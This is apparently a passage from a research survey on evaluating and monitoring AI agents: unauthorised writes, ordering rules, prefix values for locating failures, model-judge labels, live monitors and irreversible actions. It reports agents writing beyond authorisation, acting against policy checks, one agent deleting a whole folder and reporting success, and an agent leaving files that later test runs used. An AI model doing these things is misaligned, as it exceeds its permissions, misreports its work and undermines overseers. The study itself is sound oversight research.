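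Any write outside the list is collateral damage. If W(τ) is the set of writes in a run τ, then

CD(τ) = W(τ) \ (A_explicit ∪ A_implicit),

where the backslash removes the permitted writes from the set. A_explicit contains the writes that the user authorised. A_implicit contains only one kind of bookkeeping, which is marking an email as read if the agent has also dealt with it in some other way, such as by replying.

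In one task, the user asks the agent to respond to a client's urgent email complaining about a timeout. The support system also holds an open ticket about the complaint. Suppose the agent replies to the client and then adds a comment to the ticket:

- W(τ) = {reply to the email, comment on the ticket}
- Permitted writes = {reply to the email, mark the email as read}
- CD(τ) = {comment on the ticket}

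The agent has reached the goal, so a check that looks only for a reply passes the run. Four of the 11 models tested added the comment.

Each model attempted every task once, for a total of 2,211 runs. Collateral damage occurred in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of those that reached the goal. The second figure is less alarming than it looks, because 192 of the 252 runs behind it come from 45 tasks with ambiguous requests, such as an instruction to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email when there are two. The agent is supposed to ask which one, so any write before asking is a violation. These tasks have no goal conditions, so the program counts all 495 runs on them as having reached the goal, even if the agent did nothing.

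On the other 156 tasks, 60 of the 1,477 runs that reached the goal contained an unauthorised write. This rate of 4.1% (95% confidence interval 2.2% to 6.4%) is a much better estimate of how often a run that reaches the goal also contains an unauthorised write. The ambiguous tasks show a separate problem. The models were instructed to ask if a request was unclear, but they acted without asking in 38.8% of those runs.

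Many people may find a comment on a ticket helpful, and "damage" is a strong word for it. Three annotators who hadn't seen the program's verdicts judged 106 writes. They reached a clear majority on 78, and their majority view matched the program's verdict on 72 of those. On the other 28, they couldn't settle whether the user had authorised the write. Counting only writes visible to outsiders halves the overall rate of collateral damage, from 15.2% to 7.6%.

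The models differ widely under either rule. Qwen 3.5 Plus made unauthorised writes in 25.9% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 5.5%. For writes visible to outsiders, the figures were 14.4% and 2.5%. Gemini's advantage comes partly from caution. On the clear tasks, it asked an unnecessary question instead of doing the work in 17.3% of runs, more often than any other model.

### Rules about the order of events

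A check like SABench's would pass Run 4, because the customer did ask for the refund. To fail the run, an evaluator needs a rule that connects the refund to an earlier event.

Elkoussy and Perez designed AgentLTL for writing such rules. It builds on linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens always, eventually or before something else. In AgentLTL, "no refund before a policy check" becomes

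¬Called(refund) ∨ Before(check_policy, refund),

where ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or". Called(refund) is true if the agent issues a refund at any point. Before(check_policy, refund) is true if the first policy check comes earlier than the first refund, and false if either of them never happens. Without the first half of the formula, an agent that checked the policy and rightly refused a refund would break the rule.

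| | Run 1: extra search | Run 2: wrong order | Run 3: shortcut | Run 4: no policy check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step of the first policy check | 5 | 4 | 2 | – |
| Step of the first refund | 7 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Rule | pass | pass | pass | **fail** |
| State check | pass | **fail** | pass | pass |

Requiring a run to pass both checks accepts the two good runs and rejects the two bad ones, which none of the matching modes could do. The rule takes one line to write, whereas a process model needs a description of every acceptable route.

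The rule restricts the agent's path without fixing every step. The eight actions in the reference can occur in 40,320 orders. Exact matching accepts one of them, while the rule accepts half, along with any number of runs that add or leave out other steps. The rule resembles ToolSandbox's minefields, except that it forbids the refund only if it comes too early.

An agent can easily satisfy a rule this simple without doing what the company wanted. It could check the policy for order A and then refund order B. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) therefore requires the earlier evidence to concern the same item, in the same state, as the action it supports. The agent could also check the policy, learn that it forbids the refund, and issue the refund anyway. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026) found that agents frequently ran a required check and then acted against its result. A stricter rule would require every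 refund to follow a check on the same order that showed the refund was allowed. AgentLTL has tests for the arguments and results of calls, and rule writers can add their own, but they have to anticipate each loophole.

Rules can also prescribe a route. For their own benchmark, Elkoussy and Perez generated the rules from one correct run per task. These rules included the full order of the calls and how many times the agent had to make each one. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94.4% of runs but passed only 15.3% of the checks on overall order. The low score is a fair criticism of the model, because the instructions for each task spelled out the procedure. On a task with several good routes, rules generated this way would have all the same problems as a single reference trajectory.

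*Willful Disobedience* (2026) has a milder example. Its system, AgentPex, gave only 85 out of 100 to a run that τ²-bench had passed, partly because the agent hadn't looked up the reservation again after cancelling it. That step came from a plan AgentPex had predicted. Double-checking is a good habit, but skipping it breaks no rule unless the airline requires it. *PolicyGuide* (2026) took a safer approach for telecom support. Two of its authors separately worked out the required steps and their order from the company's policy and support manual, then compared their versions.

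The evaluator must also decide how much a broken rule should cost. AgentLTL gives each rule a weight, and a run's compliance score is

C = 1 − (weight of the broken rules) / (weight of all the rules).

Partial credit is useful in training, but it can make a serious breach look minor. In one of the benchmark's tasks, the weights add up to 46.5 and a rule about the order of two calls has a weight of 3, so a run that breaks only that rule still scores 0.94. The gate used by Cao, Driouich and Thomas has the opposite fault, since it penalizes misstating a baggage allowance as heavily as taking $209 instead of $69.

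### Widening the state

Checking more of the state can answer many of these objections, and it works well for unauthorised writes. The extra comment in SABench changes the ticket database, so comparing every record with a target, as Li and colleagues do in Thinkingbox, would catch it. SABench is therefore a good argument against checking only the change the user requested, but a weak one against state checks in general. Comparing final states this way would miss only unauthorised writes that the agent later reversed.

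Evaluators can also choose tasks in which skipping a check leads to the wrong result. Suppose the policy forbids 5% of requested refunds, and an agent pays them all without checking the policy. On a representative set of requests, a state check passes the agent 95% of the time. If the evaluator makes half the requests ineligible, the pass rate falls to 50%, although the state check still passes every run in which the refund happened to be allowed. This method suits rules that exist only to prevent a wrong result. It doesn't help with a rule such as asking for the customer's consent, because an agent that charges a customer without asking has wronged them even if they would have agreed.

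A more ambitious reply is to include the record of events in the state. In *Governance at the Boundary* (2026), the environment keeps an audit log of every call, with its arguments and a digest of its result, and the agent cannot control whom the log names as responsible. With such a log, the final states of Run 3 and Run 4 differ, because Run 4's log contains a refund but no policy check. Any rule about the order of logged calls can then become a condition on the end state.

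But the evaluator then has to decide which logs are acceptable, and that requires the same rule that no refund may come before a policy check. The end-state check has therefore become a trajectory check. The remaining disagreement is about how much of the log to test, and end-state advocates can still argue for testing as little as possible.

Some rules also depend on the state when the agent acts. Suppose a shop allows refunds only after delivery, and an agent refunds an order that arrives the next day. The final database shows a delivered order with a refund, which looks correct. *Governance at the Boundary* deals with this by replaying the run in a fresh copy of the environment and testing each call against the state at that moment.

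Evaluators can't establish from a log whether the agent's messages were true. A program could compare the $69 the agent quoted with the $209 it charged, if it could reliably find the quoted price in the conversation. But checking a claim that the customer's insurance covers a missed meeting requires interpreting the policy, which again takes a human or model judge, and either can make errors. Many environments, such as commercial phone apps, don't give the evaluator a full log. Evaluators also can't use logs or rules to detect breaches of unwritten professional norms, a limit that Cao, Driouich and Thomas acknowledge in their method.

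A judge that reads only the trajectory can also miss harms. In *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026) gave one model judge the trajectory and another access to the environment. Of 127 actual harms, both judges caught 66, the environment judge alone caught another 33, the trajectory judge alone caught 10, and both missed 18.

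## Can the step that lost a run be identified?

End-state checks and rules can show that a run was unacceptable, but fixing the agent, or restarting it in time, requires knowing where the run went wrong. "Where the run went wrong" can refer to at least four different steps.

### Four steps that can all differ

Suppose a customer who has bought two kettles asks for a refund on the broken one, which is in order B. The invented figures below give the agent's chance of success if it continued from each point, and the chance at the start is 0.80.

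| Step | What the agent does | Chance of success afterwards | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | finds the customer's account | 0.80 | 0 |
| 2 | searches for "kettle", where the reference lists all orders | 0.80 | 0 |
| 3 | opens order A | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 4 | checks the refund policy for order A without opening order B | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 5 | gets the payment details for order A | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 6 | issues a refund for order A | 0.20 | 0.05 |
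| 7 | closes the ticket, which makes the refund final | 0 | 0.20 |
| 8 | notifies the customer | 0 | 0 |

The agent diverges from the reference at step 2, which does no harm. The decisive step is step 4, where the chance of success falls most. The agent only reads a policy there, but it has evidently settled on the wrong kettle. The first visible mistake is step 6, which anyone reading the record would clearly call wrong. The point of no return is step 7, after which the agent has practically no chance of success.

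The wrong refund itself lowers the chance of success by only 0.05, because an agent that has settled on order A nearly always goes on to refund it. In other runs, some or all of these steps are the same step. For example, an agent that deletes the only copy of a file in its first action may do all four things at once.

### Measuring prefix values

The chances in the table are prefix values. Let Vₜ be the probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from its own history after step *t*, with the steps it has left. V₀ is its usual success rate on the task, and V_T, the value after the last step, is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed. An evaluator can estimate Vₜ as follows:

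1. Rebuild the environment as it was after step *t*.
2. Give the agent its recorded history up to that point and let it continue to the end.
3. Repeat this many times with fresh randomness, and count the successes.

If 12 of 32 continuations succeed, the estimate is 0.375. Gonuguntla forked runs in much the same way to see how long a recording stays valid.

The drop at step *t* is

Δₜ = Vₜ₋₁ − Vₜ.

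When we add up the drops, every value between the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so

Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_T = V₀ − V_T.

For a failed run, V_T is 0 and the drops add up to V₀. In the kettle example, 0.10 + 0.40 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.80. Dividing a drop by V₀ gives that step's share of the loss, which is 50% for step 4 and 25% for step 7. A negative drop means the agent partly recovered.

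A prefix value compares the agent only with its own usual behaviour, so large drops don't always coincide with mistakes. If an agent misreads a date in every attempt at a task, its chance of success is low from the start and doesn't fall when it misreads the date. Conversely, an agent's chance may fall sharply after it sensibly opens a file that happens to contain a misleading comment. Prefix values also depend on the test of success. In run 4 of the earlier refund example, the agent skipped the policy check, but the value doesn't fall at that step if the test checks only the final database.

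### Rival definitions of the decisive step

*Who Broke the System?* (2026) defines the decisive step as the earliest one where replacing the agent's action with the ideal action, then letting the run continue, would turn failure into success. This works if the agent always behaves the same way. If its behaviour varies, step 1 of the kettle run would often qualify even though the agent's first action was already ideal, because a fresh continuation from there succeeds 80% of the time.

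Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes the same difficulty with a method that redraws the agent's choice at one step and continues the run from there. Redrawing an early, irrelevant choice also redraws all the later ones, so the early step seems to matter. Shah therefore selects the latest step at which redrawing still has a clear effect. Redrawing step *t* succeeds with probability Vₜ₋₁. In the kettle run, this probability is 0.20 for step 7 and 0 for step 8, so the rule selects step 7. The rule finds the point of no return, the last step at which a different choice could still save the run, which may come well after the decisive step.

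Sometimes a failure depends on more than one step. Suppose a run fails only if the agent makes two separate errors, each with probability one half. The prefix value starts at 0.75, falls to 0.50 after the first error and to 0 after the second. The second drop is twice the first, although both errors were equally necessary. For such cases, Shah uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages a step's effect over different choices of which other steps to hold fixed and which to redraw. In this example, it gives each error 0.375. In a test on an artificial model with two necessary errors, Shah's program gave them 0.44 and 0.45, and about 0 to an irrelevant third step. So far, Shah has validated the method only on artificial models, and the demonstrations use simulated tools. *FALAT* (2026) handles joint causes by looking for the smallest set of steps whose correction would recover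 the right result.

### Prefix values for 47 failed coding runs

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured prefix values on real software issues. Their main agent was Qwen3.6-27B in a simple program for issuing shell commands. It attempted 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified eight times each, with a limit of 100 steps, and solved 68% of them on average. It solved 77 tasks every time and never solved 28. A failed run reveals little if the agent always fails that task, so the researchers took failed runs only from the 21 tasks that the agent had solved two to six times.

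To rebuild each run, they executed its recorded commands in a fresh copy of the environment and rejected the run if the output or the changed files didn't match the recording. This left 47 failed runs. They started with eight continuations at every fifth or tenth step, then looked more closely wherever the success rate had fallen sharply, with up to 32 continuations on either side of the largest drop. For the point of no return, they typically required 24 continuations without a success, which puts an upper limit of about 10% on the agent's remaining chance. The 47 curves took 15,576 continuations, an average of 331 per run.

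In one run, the agent was fixing a spacing bug in Matplotlib, a plotting library. At step 5, it read the relevant class, and 9 of 32 continuations from that point succeeded. At step 6, it decided that the spacing must be handled in a different class and ran a harmless file search to find that class. None of the 32 continuations from there succeeded.

This run is fairly typical. In 35 of the 47 runs, the decisive step came at or before the agent's first edit, and in 81% of decisive steps the agent only read something. Reading makes up 75% of all steps, so it is not a warning sign in itself. But an agent can evidently adopt a wrong idea while using ordinary tools, and Lee's comparison of tool sets would not detect this.

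In 17 runs, a single drop accounted for at least half of the total loss. In the other 30, the agent's chance of success fell more gradually. Naming one decisive step is rather arbitrary, especially for these runs, and often can't be done reliably from the measurements. When Shen and colleagues simulated repeating their whole procedure on the measured curves, only 28% of repetitions found the same decisive step, and 47% came within three steps of it. All 47 runs had a point of no return, which is easier to establish because the evaluator only has to show that the chance of success is low, without ranking several small drops.

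### What people and model judges mark

Reading a transcript and marking the first mistake takes much less work. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) collected such labels for 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. A step counts as an error if the agent commits to something that was wrong given the evidence it had at the time and that leads away from a solution. Two annotators agreed well on where the first error was, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.73 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

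Language models do much worse at this. The best of six judges found the labelled step in 26.8% of the software runs and 32.3% of the computer-use runs. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 45% for the best method and 12% for random guessing on another collection of 126 failed runs by multi-agent systems.

Rahman and colleagues found no single turning point in about 43% of failed runs across all the domains. In software, where failing tests and error messages helped agents correct a first mistake, they recovered and solved the task 72% of the time. In computer use, where the environment gives less feedback, they recovered only 19% of the time. The software results fit poorly with Rahman and colleagues' description of the first mistake as the step that decides the run. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) starts from a similar premise, that one early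 decision introduces the error behind a failure.

Shen and colleagues could check such labels against measured prefix values. They gave Rahman and colleagues' instructions to four OpenAI models (o3, GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol) and asked each to mark the first mistake in every failed run. Of the 188 answers, 26 said that there was no mistake. The other 162 fell as follows:

| Position of the label | Labels |
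|---|---|
| Before the decisive step | 67 |
| At the decisive step | 7 |
| After it, but no later than the point of no return | 45 |
| After the point of no return | 43 |

Where the measurements could only narrow the decisive step to a few candidates, a label on any of them counted as correct. In the Matplotlib run, three judges marked step 17, where the agent stated its wrong diagnosis in full, and the fourth, o3, marked step 49. In a run on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, none of the four found a mistake, although the agent's measured chance of success had fallen to zero by step 19 and seven of eight fresh attempts at the task succeeded.

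The measured decisive step is uncertain. If the true curves resemble the measured ones, even a perfect judge would match it only about 28% of the time, so a hit rate of 7 in 162, or 4%, is less bad than it sounds. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol also came within three steps of it in about a third of the runs, so their labels contain some information.

Shen and colleagues used a more direct test, which doesn't require locating the decisive step. They measured the agent's chance of success just before and just after 95 labelled steps, and found no drop at 64 of them (67%). They ran as few as 16 continuations on each side of a step, so they could easily have missed a small drop. But only four of the 95 steps showed a drop of 0.2 or more, so large drops were clearly rare. Steps labelled after the point of no return could hardly show a drop, because the agent's chance of success was already close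 to zero.

The judges also read ten successful runs without being told the outcome. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, the two newest, each marked a mistake in eight of them. GPT-5.5 and o3 marked mistakes in only four and three of them, but found none in 11 and 13 of the 47 failed runs. The marks in successful runs may be correct, since an agent can make a mistake and recover, but this makes the label a poor reason to stop a run. The two newest judges gave the same answer on 52 of the 57 runs, so they hardly count as separate opinions.

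One human annotator with a software background labelled 30 of the failed runs and the ten successful ones, also without knowing the outcomes. The annotator marked a mistake in only one successful run, but of the 23 labels on failed runs, only two were at the decisive step and ten came after the point of no return. Ten of the labelled steps had measurements on both sides, and at five of those the agent's chances of success did not drop. Claude Opus 5.5, working from the same pages, marked no mistakes in the successful runs and placed one of its 19 labels at the decisive step. Careful readers can evidently avoid false alarms without finding where the agent's chances fell, although one person can't represent people in general.

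Shen and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a weaker agent, Qwen3.5-9B, on 60 failed runs with 20,720 continuations. The four judges named the decisive step in 14 of 240 answers, and the two newest judges marked a mistake in all ten successful runs. Prefix value did not drop at 63% of the labelled steps that were measured. The prefix-value curves are harder to interpret for this agent because 58% of the continuations ran out of steps, so a falling value often means that the agent had too few steps left.

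First-mistake labels can still expose a fault that the agent repeats in every run, which a prefix value can't. Rahman and colleagues also used them to train Scout, a small model that checks each step of a run. Choosing among several finished attempts with Scout raised success on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, from 81.8% to 90.2%, and on SWE-bench from 75.6% to 78.0%. But choosing among attempts only requires telling good runs from bad ones, so these gains don't show that the labels mark the step that lost a run.

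### Restarting at the measured step

If prefix values show where a run is lost, restarting there should help. Shen and colleagues define the restart point as the first step at which a fresh start, with the steps that remain, would succeed at least 10 percentage points more often than continuing. They estimated the effect of several restart rules from their existing data:

| When to restart | Success on the failed runs | Success on a random run of the same tasks |
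|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 44% |
| At the measured restart point | 29% | 57% |
| At the decisive step | 26% | 56% |
| At the point of no return | 20% | 53% |
| At GPT-6.1 Sol's label | 32% | 40% |
| At o3's label | 12% | 41% |
| Always after step 10 | 37% | 37% |

The main result is the rise from 44% to 57%. On the failed runs alone, however, GPT-6.1 Sol's labels did slightly better than the measured restart points, and restarting every run after step 10 did best. These two rules do worse in the last column because they also interrupt runs that would have succeeded. The researchers had no curves for successful runs, so they assumed the rules based on prefix values never interrupt those runs.

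That assumption is too generous, because the agent still had a 26% chance of succeeding if it continued from the measured restart points. Restarting every run at such a point would sometimes interrupt one that would have succeeded, so 57% is best treated as an upper limit.

Shen and colleagues also tested restarts, which provides better evidence than Lee's untested estimate. They made eight fresh attempts for each of the 30 runs that had a restart point, and 39% succeeded, compared with 26% for continuing.

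In 13 of the 30 runs, though, the restart point was step 0. Restarting before the agent has done anything is the same as continuing, and these runs qualified only because of chance differences between two estimates of the same success rate. They contributed nothing to the gain. Of their 104 fresh attempts, 27 succeeded, or 26%, compared with an average prefix value of 27%. In the other 17 runs, 66 of 136 attempts succeeded, or 49%, compared with 25% for continuing. Choosing points where the measured value was low exaggerates this difference somewhat, but it is large enough to suggest that well-timed restarts help.

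As it stands, this method is impractical for rescuing a live run, because finding the restart point took hundreds of continuations. On tasks that the agent solves at least a quarter of the time, a few fresh attempts would probably have produced a solution sooner. The curves are useful in practice for training and testing predictors of the agent's chance of success that need less compute. Even a good predictor would help some agents more than others. For Qwen3.5-9B, the estimated gain at the restart point was only 5 percentage points, because an agent that solves only 34% of tasks gains less from a fresh start.

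### Where successful and failed web runs part

Chung and colleagues offer a method that needs neither continuations nor a judge. It uses their websites' record of where the agent is and what it has seen, which they call its semantic state. The researchers take a successful and a failed run of the same task and find the last state that both visited, which they call the bifurcation point.

Comparing raw actions would produce many irrelevant differences. Two agents can click on different parts of the same button, or scroll by different amounts, and end up in the same state. The six agents in the study averaged between 1.5 and 2.7 interface actions per change of semantic state.

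Chung and colleagues distinguish three ways in which runs part:

- On a wrong branch, neither agent finishes the task at its next step, but the two take different actions.
- In a delayed commit, the successful agent takes the final action, such as placing an order, while the failed agent carries on.
- In a premature commit, the failed agent takes the final action while the successful one continues to gather information.

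This gives a developer something specific to work on. Most agents entered a wrong branch by opening an item's page, but GUI-Owl, a small model for operating screens, did so by applying a filter in 31% of cases. When the small agents committed too early, 10–16% of the steps they skipped were searches, compared with 1–3% for the two strongest agents, from OpenAI and Anthropic.

The step where two runs diverge may be harmless, although Chung and colleagues describe this bifurcation as the decisive error. Its location also depends on which successful run they use. Compared with a run that opened order A and then order B, the kettle run diverges at step 4, its decisive step. Compared with a run that opened order B first, it diverges at step 3, which does much less harm. Because the state includes what the agent has seen, a failed agent that opens one extra product page may never share a state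 with the successful one again, even if the page did no harm.

Prefix values could show whether the agent's chance of success falls when it diverges from the reference. The sites are deterministic, meaning the same action in the same state always has the same result. An evaluator could therefore rebuild the last shared state, let the agent continue from just before and just after the divergence, and compare its chances of success.

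### When each method is usable

Measuring prefix values requires an environment that can be rebuilt, a reliable test of success, and an agent that sometimes succeeds at the task. Coding tasks in isolated containers come closest to meeting these requirements. Even there, Shen and colleagues could replay only 70 of 94 runs exactly. The other replays often differed because a command had printed something random. Gonuguntla's rebuilt runs matched the originals almost perfectly, but that check compared only the commands' exit codes.

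Outside such containers, a copy can be faithful in some respects but not others. *Replay Is a Family of Assertions* (2026) notes that a forked run can preserve its recorded history without reproducing the outside world. If the agent has already emailed a customer, a second continuation can't start from a world in which the customer hasn't yet read the message. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026), which studied rebuilt runs in AppWorld's simulated apps, found that database checks can miss relationships in the state that become apparent when a run continues.

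The values also hold only for one agent with one step limit, so a developer who changes the model has to measure them again. When Shen and colleagues allowed every continuation the full 100 steps in ten of the first agent's runs, the decisive step moved later in four.

A curve takes about 277 continuations without the extra measurements at labelled steps, which limits the method to failures that matter enough to investigate one by one. Letting a judge suggest the step saved little in a simulation by Shen and colleagues, even though testing a single suspected step with 32 continuations on each side would take only 64. The simulation used GPT-6.1 Sol's labels and accepted a label if the drop there was at least 0.25. The labels passed in only 40 of 940 simulated searches, and the average number of continuations fell only from 276 to 255.

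Bifurcation points suit simulators in which developers run many agents on the same tasks. Finding them requires a record of semantic states and at least one successful run of the same task. They work best if the task has a single right ending, as Chung and colleagues' tasks do. Live websites rarely provide such a record, and their contents change between runs.

When a log comes from a live system, labeling the first mistake is often the only option. The judges in Shen and colleagues' main experiment cost $53 in total, so an evaluator can afford to label every failure and look for faults that recur. A developer can then correct a recurring fault without knowing whether it was the decisive step in any particular run.

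## What each measure tells an overseer during a long run

Someone overseeing a run in progress may have minutes to decide whether the agent's work is still acceptable and whether to stop the run, without knowing how it will end, whereas a developer can spend days investigating a failed run. Many measures produce results too late for the overseer to use, or require something that isn't available during the run.

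| Measure | What it needs | When the verdict arrives | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-path scoring | a recording of the task | before the live run | how the agent acts after its own mistakes |
| Position-by-position comparison | a recording of the same task | after each step | whether a departure is good or bad |
| Sequence alignment | a recording of the same task | usually at the end | what the unmatched steps did |
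| Outcome or state check | a test of the result, or a target state | at the end, or once delayed effects settle | rules broken on the way |
| Milestones | events that every good run must reach | as the agent reaches them | harm between milestones |
| Rules | written rules and access to each call | before or just after a call | anything the rules' authors didn't foresee |
| Prefix values | a replayable environment, a test of success and many continuations | usually long after the run | faults that the agent repeats in every attempt |
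| Learned monitor | many past runs with known results | during the run | harm that those results didn't record |

### Live runs seldom have a reference

A reference trajectory exists only if somebody has already completed the task. People usually give an agent a task because nobody has done it yet, and even a routine refund involves a new customer and a new order. An overseer could put the new order number into an old recording, but the recording would still show only one way to process the refund.

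AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Evaluations is now generally available* (2026) describes an online service that samples and scores live runs. AWS documents expected tool trajectories as part of a different service, which scores batches of recorded sessions. According to Classmethod's *I tried the batch evaluation (Preview) of AgentCore Evaluations*, a user's walk-through, the online service doesn't accept reference data. Reference trajectories are therefore mainly useful before release, for checking that an update hasn't broken a procedure the developer already understands.

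### How many alarms would be false

Suppose an overseer has a reference for every run and sets an alarm that goes off when the agent diverges from it. Suppose also that 20 of 1,000 runs are harmful, and that all 20 diverge, as do 90% of the harmless runs.

| | Diverges | Doesn't diverge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Harmless runs | 882 | 98 | 980 |
| All runs | 902 | 98 | 1,000 |

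The alarm flags every harmful run, but only 20 of the 902 runs it flags, or 2.2%, are harmful. If an overseer picked runs at random, about 2% would be harmful. For at least half of the flagged runs to be harmful, the alarm could flag no more than 20 harmless runs, or about 2% of all harmless runs. The assumed false-alarm rate of 90% is not extreme, since Shu and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 worked on different files from a successful reference in 93% of comparisons.

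A monitor can also learn without a reference, using only past runs and their final results. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains one such monitor, which sorts each step into one of a small set of event types and then updates its estimate of the risk of failure. In one phone-support run, the first warning came at step 13 of 20. The agent was repeating repairs without changing the phone's network mode, a change made in a successful run of the same task.

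Huang and colleagues set the threshold so that about 10% of successful runs would trigger an alarm. The monitor then caught between 56.1% and 93.0% of failed runs, depending on the benchmark. If it detected harm equally well, it would flag 98 harmless runs and 11 to 19 harmful ones in the hypothetical example, so 10–16% of its alarms would be correct. If the overseer were instead looking for ordinary failures, and 400 of the 1,000 runs failed, 79–86% of the alarms would be correct at the same error rates. A monitor that is good enough to save computing time may therefore still be a poor detector of rare harm.

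The final results that a monitor learns from are also imperfect. Huang and colleagues separately checked five rules on τ²-bench's shop tasks and found violations in 21 of 265 runs that the benchmark had passed. A monitor trained on the benchmark's results learns to treat such runs as successes. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) uses more detailed labels, based on the first critical error that the agent never corrected. Steps before that error count as part of a valid run, even if the run later failed.

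Better training can't supply evidence that doesn't exist yet. *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026) found that only a small fraction of turns were highly relevant to a failure, and that these tended to come late. Shen and colleagues' prefix values often dropped much earlier, at or before a coding agent's first edit, so a run can apparently be headed for failure well before an observer could tell.

### Actions that nobody can undo

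A state check at the end of a run comes soon enough for a draft report, which the user can still reject, but too late for an email already sent to a customer. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions into those that change nothing, those with an exact inverse, those that someone can compensate for at a cost, and those with no remedy. In the refund example, reading the policy changes nothing, and someone can reopen a closed ticket. The company may be able to recover a wrong refund with some effort, but it can't take back a message the customer has read.

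*Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an irreversible action also limits which corrections are possible later in the run, so an early irreversible action can be especially harmful.

*AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a task in which the instructions began with archiving one file and ended with permanently deleting everything in the documents folder. The jump from one file to the whole folder suggested a mistake, and a careful agent would have asked for confirmation. Gemini 3 Flash deleted everything, including the archive folder it had just created, and reported success. A state check could show that the archive was missing, but by then the original files would be gone too.

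The overseer therefore needs a check that runs after the agent proposes a call but before the call takes effect. A program can check the call against an ordering rule like those in AgentLTL, or a list of authorised writes like SABench's. Neither requires a reference trajectory, though someone has to write the rule or list in advance.

Checking whether a command is valid requires less knowledge of the task. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested a program that inspects shell commands before they run. The program caught 95.8% of invalid commands and wrongly rejected 10.0% of valid ones. This kind of check can miss a command that deletes the wrong folder, because such a command can still be valid.

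Human approval is the other option, but it becomes impractical if someone has to approve every step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents. Some form of human involvement was apparent for 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Only 0.8% of all calls appeared irreversible, so an overseer who approved just those would review about one action in 125.

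That figure depends on recognising irreversible actions reliably, and Claude classified individual calls without seeing the whole run. It is also an average over mostly software work. An agent that answers customers' emails would need approval much more often.

As people gain experience with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, they seem to manually approve fewer actions and monitor the agent more. New users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. But experienced users interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

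### DynSTEER's stage-by-stage review

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DynSTEER*, designed a system for deciding when to stop a run. It combines milestones with forbidden actions, as ToolSandbox does, but it doesn't need a person to write them:

1. Before the run, a language model drafts several plans from the user's request, the available tools and the visible starting state. The system keeps the milestones that appear in most of the valid drafts.
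2. After each completed action, the system looks for a match among the milestones whose prerequisites the agent has already met.
3. When it finds a possible match, it scores the whole stretch of the run leading up to it on qualities such as progress, safety and recovery from errors. Simple rules do the scoring while the run is going well, and language models take over where scores are low or uncertain.
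4. It stops the run if the agent attempts a forbidden action, scores too low on a stage, or takes too many actions without making progress towards a milestone.

The test for forbidden actions applies as soon as the agent issues a call, before the tool returns a result. The other two tests apply only after the action is complete.

The system would have saved 17.74% of the agents' steps on ToolSandbox and 8.40% on 39 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of larger coding problems. These figures are estimates, because Shi and colleagues replayed finished runs and marked where the system would have stopped them.

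Stopping runs early to save steps is useful only if those runs would have failed, and the paper doesn't report how often the method stops runs that would have succeeded. One of its examples looks like such a mistake. An agent had to set a reminder, made several invalid calls, and eventually found the right tool. ToolSandbox gave the run a full score, but DynSTEER scored one stage 0.272 out of 1, low enough to trigger a stop. Shi and colleagues count this as a success because the method distinguishes a clean run from a lucky one, but stopping the run would have been a mistake for a user who just wanted the reminder.

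The DynSTEER paper also reports that its method separates models at least 85% better than scoring whole trajectories does, meaning that the models' average scores were further apart. In a test on 100 tasks, turning off the stops cut the measure of separation from 0.0528 to 0.0286. Wider separation doesn't show that the scores are more accurate, because a mistaken stop can widen the gap between two models just as a correct one can.

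The automatically written lists omitted about a quarter of the actions that ToolSandbox's experts had forbidden, so an overseer relying on them would have no protection against those actions. Keeping whatever appears in most drafts could also turn a common but unnecessary step, such as listing all the customer's orders, into a milestone. An agent that skipped that step might then appear to be stuck.

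*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) describes a system that responds to an alarm by returning the agent to an earlier checkpoint instead of stopping it. This preserves more work than the restarts that Lee and Shen and colleagues studied, but neither method can unsend an email.

### Effects that arrive after the score

Stopping the agent doesn't necessarily stop the processes it has started. Suppose the agent in Run 2 wrongly asks a payment service to refund order A, and the service processes refunds overnight. If the evaluator checks the accounts when the run ends, they will find no refund for order A and record that no money was wrongly paid out, but the refund will appear the next morning.

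Casheekar and Tangirala (2026), in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, call the missing condition outcome finality, meaning the evidence shows that no later event can change the outcome. They showed the problem by replaying a fixed series of calls in which a local service delayed a write by up to a quarter of a second. Scoring at the end of the run marked all 150 delayed writes as failures, but scoring after the service had finished marked them all as successes. They chose the delays themselves, so the experiment shows how the error arises but not how often it occurs in real benchmarks.

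A delayed write can also affect the next run. When two runs shared the service, the first run's write changed the second run's score in 150 of 200 pairs. Giving each run its own storage prevented this, as did waiting for the write to finish and then verifying a reset. Pass^k is meaningful only if attempts don't affect one another, so it needs this separation. Casheekar and Tangirala cite a real incident, reported by the UK AI Security Institute, in which an agent left instructions and files that agents in later test runs found and used.

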